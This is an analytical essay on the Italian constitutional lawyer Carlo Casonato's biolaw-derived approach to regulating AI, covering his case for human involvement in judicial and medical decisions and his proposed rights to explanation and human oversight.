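# Carlo Casonato's constitutional approach to regulating artificial intelligence

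## Who Casonato is and the method he brought from biolaw

Carlo Casonato is an Italian constitutional lawyer at the University of Trento who has written since 2019 on how the law should treat artificial intelligence. He holds that constitutional principles much older than the technology can direct how people develop and use it, and he calls AI directed in this way "constitutionally oriented AI". He also holds that these principles support new rights, including rights to an explanation of an automated decision and to have a person play a significant part in it. He came to the subject from biolaw, the law that deals with medicine and the life sciences, and much of his method dates from before he wrote on AI.

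His field is comparative constitutional law, and BioDiritto's *MEDICINE+* page, for a research project on AI in medicine that he leads, still listed him as a full professor in February 2026. From 2022 to 2025 he held a Jean Monnet Chair on AI and EU law, an EU-funded teaching post. He also sat on Italy's National Bioethics Committee, which advises the government and parliament on ethical problems in the life sciences and health care (Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, 2026). He was a member in 2017, and the author's note to his *El bioderecho en el siglo XXI* (2020) still gave him that title, but his University of Trento profile now lists him as a former member. The profile also says that he "was part of" the Global Partnership on AI, an international body linked to the OECD, while the university's page for the Jean Monnet Chair still calls him a member. The profile is probably newer, because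 it credits him with more publications.

Casonato's teaching shows his move from biolaw to AI. Before he held the AI chair, he ran a Jean Monnet module on European law and the life sciences. Its early 2019 programme, listed in the University of Trento's *Meeting the Expert* (2019), opened with the constitutional judge Marta Cartabia speaking on biolaw in the age of the courts. Two weeks later, Andrea Simoncini of the University of Florence lectured on AI and fundamental freedoms.

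Casonato also founded the *BioLaw Journal*, which published its first issue in 2014, and remains its chief editor. A scholar's CV published by Regione Basilicata (2024) lists it as class A, the top grade in Italy's official journal ratings. The journal still centres on medicine and genetics, but it has an AI and Law section and has given Italian lawyers a regular place to debate the technology, with a focus on AI in 2019, a forum in 2020 and a focus on AI in the courts in 2021.

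### The 2017 proposal

Casonato set out the method in that journal, in *21st Century BioLaw* (2017). The article starts from a mismatch between science and legislation. Scientists expect later work to correct their results, often within a few years, while a statute takes a long time to pass and people plan their lives around it. Members of parliament and judges rarely have the training to follow the science, which also raises questions, such as the status of an embryo, on which citizens disagree deeply. Cases differ in small but important ways, so general and abstract rules fit them poorly. One risk is that lawmakers, unsure of both the science and the ethics, do nothing.

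Casonato used gene editing as a recent example. In 2015 a group in Guangzhou used the editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 on 86 non-viable human embryos to try to change the gene responsible for the blood disease β-thalassaemia. Of the 54 embryos that survived, 28 showed the intended change, and some of those also had unexpected mutations. Scientists broadly agreed that no one should transfer an edited embryo to a womb, but they disagreed about whether to edit spare embryos in the laboratory.

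In the same year, the psychologist Steven Pinker had advised bioethicists to get out of the way of research. Casonato thought this an exaggeration, though he granted that lawyers and philosophers had sometimes put up unreasonable obstacles. He pointed to the $3 billion that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay in the United States over unlawful promotion and missing safety data. He also cited a British survey in which 58% of respondents knew of scientists who felt tempted or pressed to compromise on research integrity. His main reason for disagreeing with Pinker was constitutional. Constitutionalism began as a way to protect rights and to limit the legislature, the executive and the courts. Casonato extends it to every form of power, "social, economic or precisely scientific", and concludes that no such power may be left to regulate itself. His later work on AI depends heavily on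 this step, because private companies hold so much of the power over AI.

From the three difficulties he derives three requirements. Law for the life sciences should be open, updated and attentive.

**Openness** means that rule-makers consider scientific evidence and the public's ethical views before they decide. Casonato's fullest example is the British law on mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty genetic material in a woman's egg with another woman's so that the child does not inherit a disease. Before Parliament approved it in 2015, the fertility regulator reviewed its safety three times and consulted the public, an independent ethics council reported on it, and Parliament's science office briefed members. His counterexample is Italy's Law 40 of 2004 on assisted reproduction. The Italian Parliament had no structured channel for scientific advice, and the Constitutional Court had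 to correct the statute several times.

Casonato's argument goes beyond good procedure. In 2002 the Constitutional Court struck down a law of the Marche region that banned electroconvulsive therapy and psychosurgery. In 2009 it struck down the part of Law 40 that required doctors to transfer all the embryos they had created, up to three, at once. Casonato reads the two decisions together to mean that a legislature may not forbid a treatment shown to be effective in the medical literature, or impose one shown to be dangerous, because either would infringe the right to health in Article 32 of the Constitution. Shared scientific results thus become what he calls an "interposed parameter". They have no constitutional rank themselves, but they give content to a constitutional right, and a court can measure a statute against them.

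**Updateness**, Casonato's own coinage, means that the law provides for its own revision. The strong version is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Israel used one for its ban on genetic engineering, and Rhode Island for its ban on reproductive cloning. The weak version obliges or invites parliament to review the law, every seven years under the French bioethics law and every three under Canada's 2004 act on assisted reproduction. Casonato gives two reasons for revision. One is that scientific change can make a rule obsolete. For example, the Latin maxim that the mother is always certain no longer holds when one woman provides the egg and another carries the child. The other is that public attitudes can shift even when the science hasn't changed. He also sees a political benefit in revision, since the losing side in a moral dispute knows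 that the question will be reopened.

**Attentiveness** means leaving room for the particular case. A patient who refuses life-saving treatment out of a fear of needles is in a different position from a Jehovah's Witness, or from someone in the last stage of a painful illness. Law 40 again failed to leave this room. It admitted only infertile couples to assisted reproduction, which excluded couples in which one partner had HIV, even though cleaning the sperm in a laboratory could have protected both the partner and the child. The ministry's guidelines then admitted these couples through what Casonato calls "interpretive acrobatics", reasoning that a man with HIV ought to wear a condom, which prevents conception, so the couple counted as infertile. He prefers the French and British arrangement, in which parliament sets the principles and a specialist agency issues detailed rules and licences.

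He concedes that each requirement can go wrong. Expert bodies may displace an elected parliament or serve their own interests. If the law changes every time new research is published, people cannot rely on it, and rules tailored to each case may treat like cases differently. He writes that the problem is where to draw the line, but he offers no formula for deciding how far each requirement should go, which leaves the hardest part to whoever applies the method.

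### Carrying the method over to AI

The 2017 article does not discuss AI and mentions robotics once, in a list of further areas. How well the method transfers to AI depends on what kind of object AI is.

Most current AI rests on machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, for instance that the bank refuses a loan below a certain income. In machine learning, the programmer supplies many examples, called the training data, and a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit those examples. To build a system for reading X-rays, engineers might start with several hundred thousand images and the diagnosis doctors gave for each. The system guesses a diagnosis, the procedure measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and this repeats many times. The result is a very long list of numbers that works, though nobody wrote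 rules for reading X-rays. An engineer can read every number and still be unable to say why the system identified a tumour in a particular X-ray. Such a system is called a black box because its inputs and outputs are known but the steps between them cannot be followed. Researchers can now recover some of those steps, but seldom enough to give a patient a full explanation. BioDiritto notes that a doctor may therefore be unable to give reasons for a decision or check it, and may come to rely on the machine and lose skill.

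AI therefore shares the features that worried Casonato in genetics. It is technical and contested, it changes fast, and the same technique is used in hospitals, courts and banks. The French bioethics law is a good test because it combines all three requirements and has since had to deal with AI. Before the 2011 revision, the government held public assemblies on bioethics, the *États généraux*. The law that followed required Parliament to re-examine the whole subject within seven years, and a specialist agency handled its application. In the next revision, completed in August 2021, Parliament added an article requiring health professionals who use a machine-learning device for prevention, diagnosis or care to make sure that the patient knows. The compulsory review gave Parliament an occasion to regulate a technology that had hardly figured in the 2011 debate.

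The French example also shows that legislatures can miss review deadlines. The review due in 2018 finished three years late, and the revision of the first bioethics laws, passed in 1994, took ten years instead of the promised five. Parliament faces no sanction for missing a review date. With a sunset clause the law would expire, but patients would then lose their right to be told. The interval between reviews also matters. A 2019 law with France's seven-year interval would have reached its first review in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT was released. With Canada's three-year interval, it would have been reviewed in 2022 and 2025. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI regulation also included updating mechanisms.

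Openness is harder to achieve for AI than for embryology because many of the people who understand the largest systems work for the firms that sell them, which is the conflict of interest Casonato warned of. His argument that science limits parliament can also favour AI. If medical researchers came to agree that a diagnostic system catches cancers doctors miss, a statute banning it could be challenged on the same grounds as the Marche ban on electroconvulsive therapy. A company's own figures would not be enough, because the argument depends on results accepted across the field.

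On attentiveness, the EU has taken the opposite approach. In an interview for FBK Magazine's *AI Act* (2024), Casonato explained that the Union had chosen one comprehensive law graded by risk over separate rules for medicine, agriculture, justice or public administration. His Trento colleague Giulia Olivato said in the same interview that applying such a horizontal law to particular uses was one of the main challenges. Judging by the 2017 article, the remedy would be an agency on the French or British model, with the power to write detailed rules for one sector.

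### Whether each science needs its own law

Not everyone who worked in biolaw thinks it should exist as a field. In *From Biolaw to Technological Innovation in Law*, Santosuosso (2019) looked back on more than three decades of work on law, medicine and science and concluded that it makes little sense to cultivate a separate field of law for each scientific field. He extended this conclusion to technology and law as a whole. If Santosuosso is right, making biolaw a separate field was a mistake, and creating a separate law of AI would repeat it. The same book contains Casonato's *The Essential Features of 21st Century Biolaw* (2019), which is a version of the 2017 proposal, and *Approach to Biolaw as an Autonomous Juridical Discipline*, which takes the opposite side from Santosuosso.

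Casonato's proposal offers a partial answer. He derives the three requirements from the complexity, speed and variety of the subject, and this reasoning does not depend on the subject being alive. The underlying principle, that every power needs a legal limit, belongs to general constitutional law. This defends the method but concedes much of Santosuosso's position. The University of Hamburg describes time-limited decisions and public participation as forms of risk regulation that biolaw also uses, but adds that biolaw needs more. Casonato cites a 2013 British government manual that recommends sunset and review clauses for several topics.

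Biolaw does have its own stock of cases and a habit of comparison. Pizzetti (2025), in *Global Law and National Law in Life Sciences and Technology*, treats it as an established area with a constitutional dimension and shows that judges draw on foreign rulings. Italy's Court of Cassation relied on two American judgments in a 2007 case about an incompetent patient at the end of life. In 2024 the Constitutional Court, ruling on assisted suicide, cited courts in Germany, Austria, Spain, Canada and the United Kingdom. Lawyers working on AI can adopt this habit without first settling whether their field is a discipline, so Santosuosso's objection counts much more against the label than against the method.

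Knoppers and Beauvais (2021), in a later piece in Casonato's own journal, object to genetic exceptionalism, the belief that genetic data deserve special legal treatment simply because they are genetic. The title, *Basta con il biolaw* ("enough with biolaw"), suggests a second attack on biolaw as a whole, but their objection is narrower. As an example of the harm, they report that researchers lacked genetic data from COVID-19 patients in the early months of the pandemic, partly because nobody could have obtained consent in advance for studies that did not yet exist. They want flexible rules and room for professional discretion, which puts them close to Casonato. They also propose asking how a kind of data differs from others in what it does. Genetic data and postal codes, for example, both give a probabilistic view of a person's future health.

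The same test is useful for checking any proposal for rights that apply only to AI. Discrimination by a machine may not need a new right, since equality law already forbids the result whoever or whatever produced it. The case for a new right is stronger when a system is opaque. A person can ask an official for reasons and dispute them, even if the official's account is incomplete or self-serving, but there may be nobody who can give the reasons for an opaque system's decision.

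## What the Italian Constitution says about AI, and why he wants it to assist and not replace people

Casonato published three essays on AI in 2019, and much of his later work builds on them. The shortest, *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale*, sets out which decisions he thinks people should keep making. *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto costituzionale* is a longer survey, in which he says the main issue AI raises is the "decision paradigm", the question of who or what decides. *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale* summarises parts of the survey and goes through the Italian Constitution article by article.

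The Constituent Assembly drafted the Italian Constitution in 1946 and 1947, when nobody could foresee AI. Casonato thinks its principles still apply because they can adapt. He looks to them for both reasons to promote the technology and limits on it.

### The articles he relies on

Articles 9, 33 and 41 provide the general frame. Article 9 commits the Republic to promoting scientific and technical research, and Article 33 declares science free. Article 41 protects private enterprise but forbids it to conflict with social utility or to harm safety, liberty or human dignity. Parliament added health and the environment to that list in 2022. Constitutions mainly bind the state, but a handful of companies hold most of the data, so Article 41 matters for AI because it gives Parliament an express ground for limiting them. Casonato compares these companies' power to that of Hobbes's Leviathan, the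 sovereign to whom people surrender their freedom, because users hand over their data piece by piece in return for apps.

Article 1 says that sovereignty belongs to the people, and Article 48 makes the vote free and secret. Casonato thinks profiling threatens both. A company can use AI to infer a person's tastes and opinions from searches, purchases and phone use, then send each voter political messages to match, many of them false. He describes four problems for democracy. Voters take a partial selection of information to be complete and neutral. They can hardly check it, partly because nobody can follow how the system produced it. Sources of information become less varied, so voters meet fewer opposing arguments. Finally, those who can sway enough votes to change a result exercise in practice the sovereignty that formally belongs to the people.

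His example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a quiz app. According to the Italian data protection authority, 57 Italians installed the app, which also collected data on 214,077 others who had not. The authority fined Facebook €1 million in June 2019. The case is better evidence of intrusion into people's privacy than of any effect on elections. Casonato thinks the firm probably influenced the Brexit vote, but Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2020 that it had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. The first three problems don't depend on this example, because they concern what voters can see and check.

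Article 4 requires the Republic to make the right to work effective, and Article 35 covers vocational training. Drawing largely on a 2018 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute, Casonato expected repetitive jobs that need few digital skills to fall from 40% to 30% of demand within ten years, and highly technical jobs to rise from 40% to 50%. He also expected countries that invested in AI to gain 20–25% in extra growth, and the others to lose it. He concludes that Italy should reform its schools, universities and professional training quickly. But he expects the change to come too fast for unskilled workers to move into skilled jobs. If so, better training will mostly help the next generation. He says little about what Article 4 requires for the workers who lose their jobs.

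Article 3 guarantees equality, which AI can advance or undermine. Casonato examines this effect in health, which Article 32 protects, and in the courts, where Article 111 requires judges to give reasons. He discusses other fields more briefly. Drones that spray only diseased plants would serve the environment and public health, while drones that kill suspected terrorists abroad could conflict with Article 11, in which Italy renounces war as a means of settling disputes.

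These articles do not all bind in the same way. A higher court can annul a judgment that lacks the reasons Article 111 requires. But Article 4 sets a goal for Parliament and leaves it to choose the means, so a citizen could hardly sue over a school curriculum that leaves out AI.

### Whether a constitution can keep up

Avbelj (2024) does not accept that old principles can be extended this far, and argues in *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society* that AI has made conventional constitutional theory obsolete. That theory assumes a state with final authority over its territory, a people that governs itself, and individuals who reason together in public. Avbelj thinks technology is eroding all three. Global companies rival states in power, automated systems make decisions that citizens cannot understand, and personalised feeds fragment public debate. People are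 also losing their monopoly on constructing social reality, because AI now produces new texts and images and may in time become a source of norms.

Casonato's writings contain an answer, which builds on his 2017 argument that no power may regulate itself. Constitutionalism first limited kings, then judges and parliaments, and later the power to amend constitutions, so limiting the companies that control data is a further step. In *L'intelligenza artificiale e il diritto pubblico comparato ed europeo* (2022), he argues that both the limits on power and the guarantees of rights need adapting to AI, and he identifies new powers to limit and new rights to guarantee. Avbelj's view is fairly close to this, since he believes that the old functions of constitutions, including self-rule and limiting power, are more necessary than ever. Parts of Avbelj's case also depend on machines that may never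 exist, such as conscious robots that share in government.

His objection is much stronger on enforcement. Lawyers can adapt a principle perfectly and still fail to restrain a company based abroad. The €1 million fine came in a year when Facebook took in more than $70 billion. Casonato concedes the difficulty, and the challenges he lists include regulating sectors that private firms dominate and the need for global rules. Another drawback of adaptability is that principles as general as dignity and social utility are compatible with many different rules, so someone still has to choose among them. Casonato's own clearest choice concerns decisions about individuals.

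### Why he rejects replacement

In *Potenzialità e sfide*, Casonato argues that AI should not replace people in any decision that involves discretion and matters to the person concerned. An automated system may run a city's traffic lights, but he would not let one grant driving licences on its own. He objects more strongly to letting one decide alone on admission to intensive care, the withdrawal of life support, gun licences, bail or criminal verdicts. AI may assist with all of these decisions. He calls this a form of subsidiarity, in which people and machines each do what they do best.

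The opposing view Casonato discusses most is that of Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. As Casonato reports it, Kahneman held that feelings and personal history distort human decisions, and that people decide first and invent sensible reasons afterwards. AI, on this view, would "make better choices for the individual because it will be noise free". Noise in Kahneman's sense is unwanted variation, as when two judges pass different sentences for the same offence. A fixed scoring system removes it by giving the same answer to the same case every time, though that answer may be wrong.

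Casonato bases his reply on one philosophical premise and three technical ones: AI is narrow, it is not neutral, and it is opaque.

He calls AI narrow because a system may be unbeatable at one task and still fall far short of the full range of human abilities. He adds that even at their own task, image-recognition systems make mistakes that any person would notice. This is now the most outdated of his premises, because single general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and work through medical cases, although they still make odd errors, especially with images.

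AI is not neutral because people choose the algorithm and the examples it learns from, so their assumptions pass into its results. This argument still holds because it does not depend on how capable the system is. In a 2020 article on the courts, *Intelligenza artificiale e giustizia*, Casonato adds a weaker argument from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that mathematics contains statements nobody can prove or disprove from its axioms. Researchers have found similar limits in machine learning, but a limit on what mathematicians can prove gives no reason to think that a particular bail score is biased.

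Casonato argues that opacity is a problem because people can't check whether an AI system's steps are sound if they can't follow them. People can still test the results, as they do with a drug whose mechanism they don't understand. Whether good results are enough depends on the decision, and differs between courts and hospitals.

He grants that all three technical premises may one day no longer hold, since engineers may build general AI, systems may take control of their own programming, and research may explain how they work. He thinks the philosophical premise would still hold, because some human qualities will never have an artificial substitute. He takes examples of these qualities from several scientists, including imagination from the physicist Peter Higgs, consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and empathy from the physicist Roberto Cingolani. He adds doubt, curiosity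 and knowing that one does not know.

This is closer to a list of expert opinions than to an argument. Even if the experts are right, Casonato can't conclude that a person must take part in every important decision unless he also shows that each decision calls for the quality in question and that the person supplies it. Empathy matters a great deal when a doctor and a family discuss ending life support, but very little when someone looks for a tumour on a scan. An official who signs whatever the system recommends brings no imagination or doubt to the decision. The philosophical premise therefore supports human involvement where understanding another person is part of the task, but not in every important decision.

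### Courts

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Casonato reports that it relies on a 137-item questionnaire, which has no question about race but includes items that correlate with it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when one group has a higher rate of rearrest, no imperfect score can be equal in both senses. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality the score should meet, and the need for that choice is good evidence for Casonato's view that such systems are not neutral.

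He sets against it *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used about 758,000 New York cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, which they count as crime, and simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. The simulation cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime, and it could reduce racial disparities at the same time. (Casonato swaps the two figures in the main text of *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, but his 2020 article has them right.) Nobody can know for certain how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them. Even so, this is serious evidence for Kahneman's view, and it concerns bail, one of the decisions Casonato most wants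 people to keep.

Casonato argues that a court owes people reasons as well as accuracy. Article 111 of the Constitution requires reasons, so he regards any ruling by an opaque system as automatically unconstitutional. Critics could object that a judge's brain is also opaque, and the Italian jurist Piero Calamandrei described a judge's reasons as a defence composed after the decision. Casonato replies that the reasons are valuable whenever the judge composed them, because the parties can test them. Italy's Court of Cassation, for example, can quash a criminal judgment whose reasons are missing, contradictory or manifestly illogical.

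This is a good reply to Kahneman, but it creates a problem for Casonato's own argument. Language models can now write plausible legal reasons. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but Casonato does not treat the same mismatch as a fatal defect in a judge. If the Court of Cassation can test a machine's reasons as it tests a judge's, Article 111 alone may not rule the machine out.

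Casonato has other legal objections. The rights to a defence and to an adversarial trial might require letting both sides help choose the system's training data. A system that learns from past rulings would tend to repeat them and slow the development of the law. He also sees a dilemma over appeals: appealing to a stronger computer would imply that the first one had erred, while appealing to a human judge would imply that human justice is better. This dilemma is not very convincing, because legal systems allow appeals on the basis that any first decision can be wrong, and letting a human judge review a quick automated ruling need not imply more than that. Casonato accepts that new technology and procedural reform could meet all these objections.

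Casonato thinks no reform could change the relation between judge and judged. He appeals to Magna Carta, which promised free men the judgment of their peers, and argues that a machine cannot be anyone's peer, however capable it becomes. Under Article 101, judges administer justice in the name of the people, and he sees their written reasons as a way of accounting to the people for how they use that authority. The appeal to Magna Carta is loose, since the barons of 1215 meant men of their own rank, and Italy's career judges are not peers in that sense. Article 101 gives his argument better support, because it fits the view that someone must answer for a judgment, which a machine cannot do however well it writes. This reason for human judges does not depend on empathy or on any limit of the technology, but it applies to courts and not to banks or employers.

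Italian law now matches his position. Law 132 of 2025, the national statute on AI, reserves to magistrates every decision on interpreting the law, weighing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Casonato wavers over small cases. In the 2020 article he considers letting the parties choose an automated procedure for minor claims or for damages that courts set from a table, but then says that courts should avoid delegating decisions completely, even in minor cases.

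The bias and opacity of COMPAS are problems even when it only assists a judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a COMPAS score whose workings were a trade secret, because the judge had also relied on other factors. In *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale* (2021), Casonato warns that judges may find it safer to follow the machine than to take personal responsibility for departing from it.

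### Medicine

In 2019 Casonato imagined a robot doctor that analyses millions of pieces of clinical data, compares each patient with many similar cases, never tires and treats everyone alike. He worries that it would treat everyone with the same detachment. Law 219 of 2017, on informed consent and advance directives, refers to a relationship of care and trust. In *Diritto ed etica professionale* (2025) he adds that the law describes a meeting between the patient's autonomy and the doctor's competence and responsibility, which he considers incompatible with an artificial party. The constitutional support for human doctors is weaker than for human judges, because Parliament could amend Law 219 and Article 111 does not oblige doctors to give reasons.

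By 2025 he worried less that AI would replace doctors outright than that doctors would keep the final say but stop exercising it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to overrate a machine's output, and he fears doctors will lose skill as a result. He also calls AI a possible Trojan horse, because a public hospital that buys a commercial system may import the seller's priorities, such as a preference for more expensive drugs. To show how such systems can discriminate, he cites an American program that gave Black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less ill.

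His remedies rely heavily on doctors, who he thinks should help design the systems, monitor how they perform in use and train to interpret their results. Casonato, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe a project to draw up guidelines with the help of health professionals. He has also written for doctors, contributing a chapter on AI-assisted telemedicine to *Una nuova deontologia Spunti di riflessione* (2024), a collection on medical ethics from FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' professional bodies.

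Results from 2026 give some support to his preference for AI that assists people. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January, radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms. It also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance. A radiologist still looked at every image, but the AI replaced much of the second radiologist's work. It sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist instead of two read those it rated lower. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work.

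Casonato's position is harder to reconcile with a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The company's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. These figures come from simulations and do not measure how well physicians would do with the system's help. Still, the gap is so large that a doctor who overrules the system may often leave the patient worse off. Article 32 could then be an argument against requiring a human role in diagnosis, since Casonato argued in 2017 that a legislature may not forbid a treatment of proven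 effectiveness.

His 2019 test offers a solution because it protects decisions that involve discretion. There is a right answer to whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and trials can show whether doctors or AI systems find it more often. But whether an eighty-year-old should have surgery depends on what that patient wants from the years ahead, so the care and trust in Law 219 clearly matter to that decision. Italy's national bioethics committee (Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica), whose voting members did not include Casonato, was more cautious in *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). It wants a doctor to remain responsible for the diagnosis as well, but it asks only for sufficient and clinically relevant reasons and does not make full explainability an absolute requirement. It has grave doubts about replacing people in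 mental health care, where the relationship with the therapist is a basic part of the treatment.

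## The new rights he proposes

If AI is to assist people rather than replace them, those affected need a legal way to insist on that. Informed consent is the usual protection against the misuse of people's data, but Casonato thinks it no longer works online.

In *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale*, Casonato points out that almost everyone accepts an app's terms without reading them. Consent began as a way to keep personal data private, but companies now use it to get people's formal agreement to data collection. He calls this "knowingly disinformed" consent, because people know they haven't read what they accept. He considers the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, a weak safeguard because it still treats consent as the cornerstone of protection. Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to process data, so he overstates its role, but he fairly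 describes how most apps obtain permission.

Casonato relies on Article 41 of the Italian Constitution, under which Parliament could limit what companies do with data even when users have consented. In *AI and Constitutionalism* (2021), he argued that users resemble employees, whom labour law protects because they are too weak to bargain with a large employer. He wants to avoid open paternalism, but he doesn't say which uses of data the state should forbid even when the user is willing. Most of the limits he wants would have to come from the EU, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that member states may not add their own rules on when consent makes processing lawful.

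In medical research, by contrast, he argues that consent rules are too strict. Like Knoppers and Beauvais, he objects that patients cannot consent in advance to studies nobody has thought of yet. He would let patients give one broad consent to future trials, or presume their consent unless they opt out. Ethics committees would review each study, and regulators would stop drug companies from using the data only for profit.

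### The three rights of 2019

In the 2019 essay Casonato proposes rights to an explanation, to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and to a decision with a significant human component. The facts of *SCHUFA* show what these rights would mean in practice. A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, whom the judgment calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA produces scores that estimate how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

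The right to an explanation covers the steps by which the machine reached its result. Casonato wants the logic described in terms the person can understand, since most people could not follow a technical account. He is extending the duties to give reasons that already bind judges under Article 111 and public offices under Law 241 of 1990. The right would apply to every decision, public or private, that can affect a person's legal position. This would be a big change for companies, which can generally refuse a contract without saying why. OQ would learn which facts had lowered her score and roughly how much each had counted.

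Some experts object that nobody can meet such a duty when the system is a black box. Casonato replies that a decision without understandable reasons lacks legitimacy, so the right holds even when those reasons are hard to give. He adds that researchers are working both on explaining these systems and on replacing them, and cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. His reply would in effect ban opaque systems from any decision that matters, though he does not put it that way. The ban might do little harm in lending, since lenders have long used simple scorecards that add up points for income, debts and missed payments. It would do more harm in medicine if the opaque system were also the more accurate one.

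The right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine has less basis in existing law. Casonato took the idea from a question raised in 2018 by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. He bases the right on dignity and on people's interest in understanding the consequences of what they do. A machine could instantly send everything said to it to the cloud, and someone who confides in it may expect an empathy it cannot offer. If OQ had applied through a chatbot, she would have had the right to know it was a machine before explaining why she had once missed a payment.

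Casonato's criticism of consent could also apply to this right, because people might click away a notice that says "you are talking to an AI system" as they do other messages. He does not discuss this objection, but the comparison is only partly fair, because a single short fact is much easier to take in than twenty pages of terms. He does concede, in a footnote to the 2021 chapter, that in a few areas people may benefit from not knowing that they are talking to an AI system. A more serious weakness is that the right concerns the interlocutor and not the decision-maker. If a human clerk took OQ's application and a machine then decided it, the clerk could truthfully tell OQ that she was dealing with a person.

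The right to a human component fills part of this gap. It requires that a person play a significant part in the process, though a machine may do most of the work. Casonato connects it with the old right to judgment by one's peers and with Article 28, which makes public officials directly liable when they violate rights. A person can catch errors and bias, check the reasoning and answer for the result. In OQ's case, an employee of the lender would look at her file and could grant the loan despite the score.

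Casonato raises the strongest objection himself, that the employee will follow the machine, as he fears judges and doctors will. He calls this the "sheep effect", a term from the French jurist Antoine Garapon. An employee who approves OQ's loan against the score will be blamed if she defaults, but nobody will blame an employee who refuses it. In *Unlocking the Synergy*, Casonato (2023) concludes that real oversight needs someone with the skill to understand the system and the courage to contradict it, and he speaks half-ironically of a "right to the hero". He proposes training, support and real authority for the people who oversee AI systems. This would help with skill, but it would not remove the employee's incentive to agree with the score, so the lender would also have to stop penalising reasonable decisions that turn out badly.

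### Simoncini's principles

Andrea Simoncini, a constitutional lawyer from Florence who lectured in Casonato's 2019 programme, reached similar conclusions around the same time. Casonato notes that Simoncini's *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* (2019) treats the need for human involvement in decisions as a principle of non-exclusivity, and the need for transparency as principles of knowability and comprehensibility. In December 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, applied knowability, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination to automated decisions by public offices. It defined knowability as everyone's right to know that an automated process concerning them exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. This is wider than Casonato's right to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine. A lender bound by it would have to tell OQ about the score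 even if she had spoken only to a human clerk.

The two also differ on where to find support in the Constitution. Casonato starts from the duty of judges to give reasons, in Article 111, and extends it beyond the courts. Simoncini (2023) connects his principles with Article 24, under which everyone may go to court to protect their rights, and explores a constitutional right to comprehensible technological language. Article 24 is the better basis for private decisions, because anyone may need to sue a bank over a refusal, and it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. Article 111 concerns courts, so applying it to a bank takes some argument.

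### How the list changed

Casonato revised his list in 2021 and again in 2023.

| Right | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an explanation | Listed | Listed | Part of informed consent |
| To know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine | Listed | Listed | Part of informed consent |
| To a significant human component | Listed | Listed | New right: "human in the loop" |
| To privacy adjusted to the field | – | Listed | – |
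| To free education on AI | – | Listed | – |
| To non-discrimination | – | – | Old right, adapted |
| To discontinuity | – | – | New right |
| To a human environment | – | – | New right |
| To AI | – | – | New right |

The privacy right he proposed in 2021 would be stronger online and weaker in medical research, reflecting his two complaints about consent. He also ties it to discrimination, so it could support a ban on facial recognition in public places. It could stop an agency from scoring OQ on her shopping or phone use even if she had ticked a consent box. The right to education would begin in elementary school and continue through university and professional training, because he thinks the other rights will achieve little if people do not understand AI. Education might help OQ see that she has grounds for a challenge, but it would do less for consent, since people who could understand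 the terms also skip them.

In 2023 Casonato treated the rights to an explanation and to know whether one is dealing with a machine as updated forms of informed consent. This is odd, because two years earlier he had declared informed consent dead as a protection for privacy. Both rights give people information, but neither lets them refuse anything. OQ would learn why she did not get the loan, but nobody would ask for her consent. The term "informed consent" fits medicine better, where a patient who learns that a doctor is using AI can still decline the treatment.

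Casonato usefully points out that cleaning a system's training data does not solve the problem of discrimination, because a system can draw a discriminatory conclusion from accurate figures. He describes one that treated race as a sign of dangerousness because African Americans make up a larger share of US prisoners. Similarly, OQ could get a lower credit score because people in her neighbourhood have repaid less often, even if every figure behind the score were true. German law forbids scores based only on address data, but allows addresses as one factor. Casonato's remedy is human oversight, but an employee who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across thousands. Regular statistical audits would be better at detecting such patterns.

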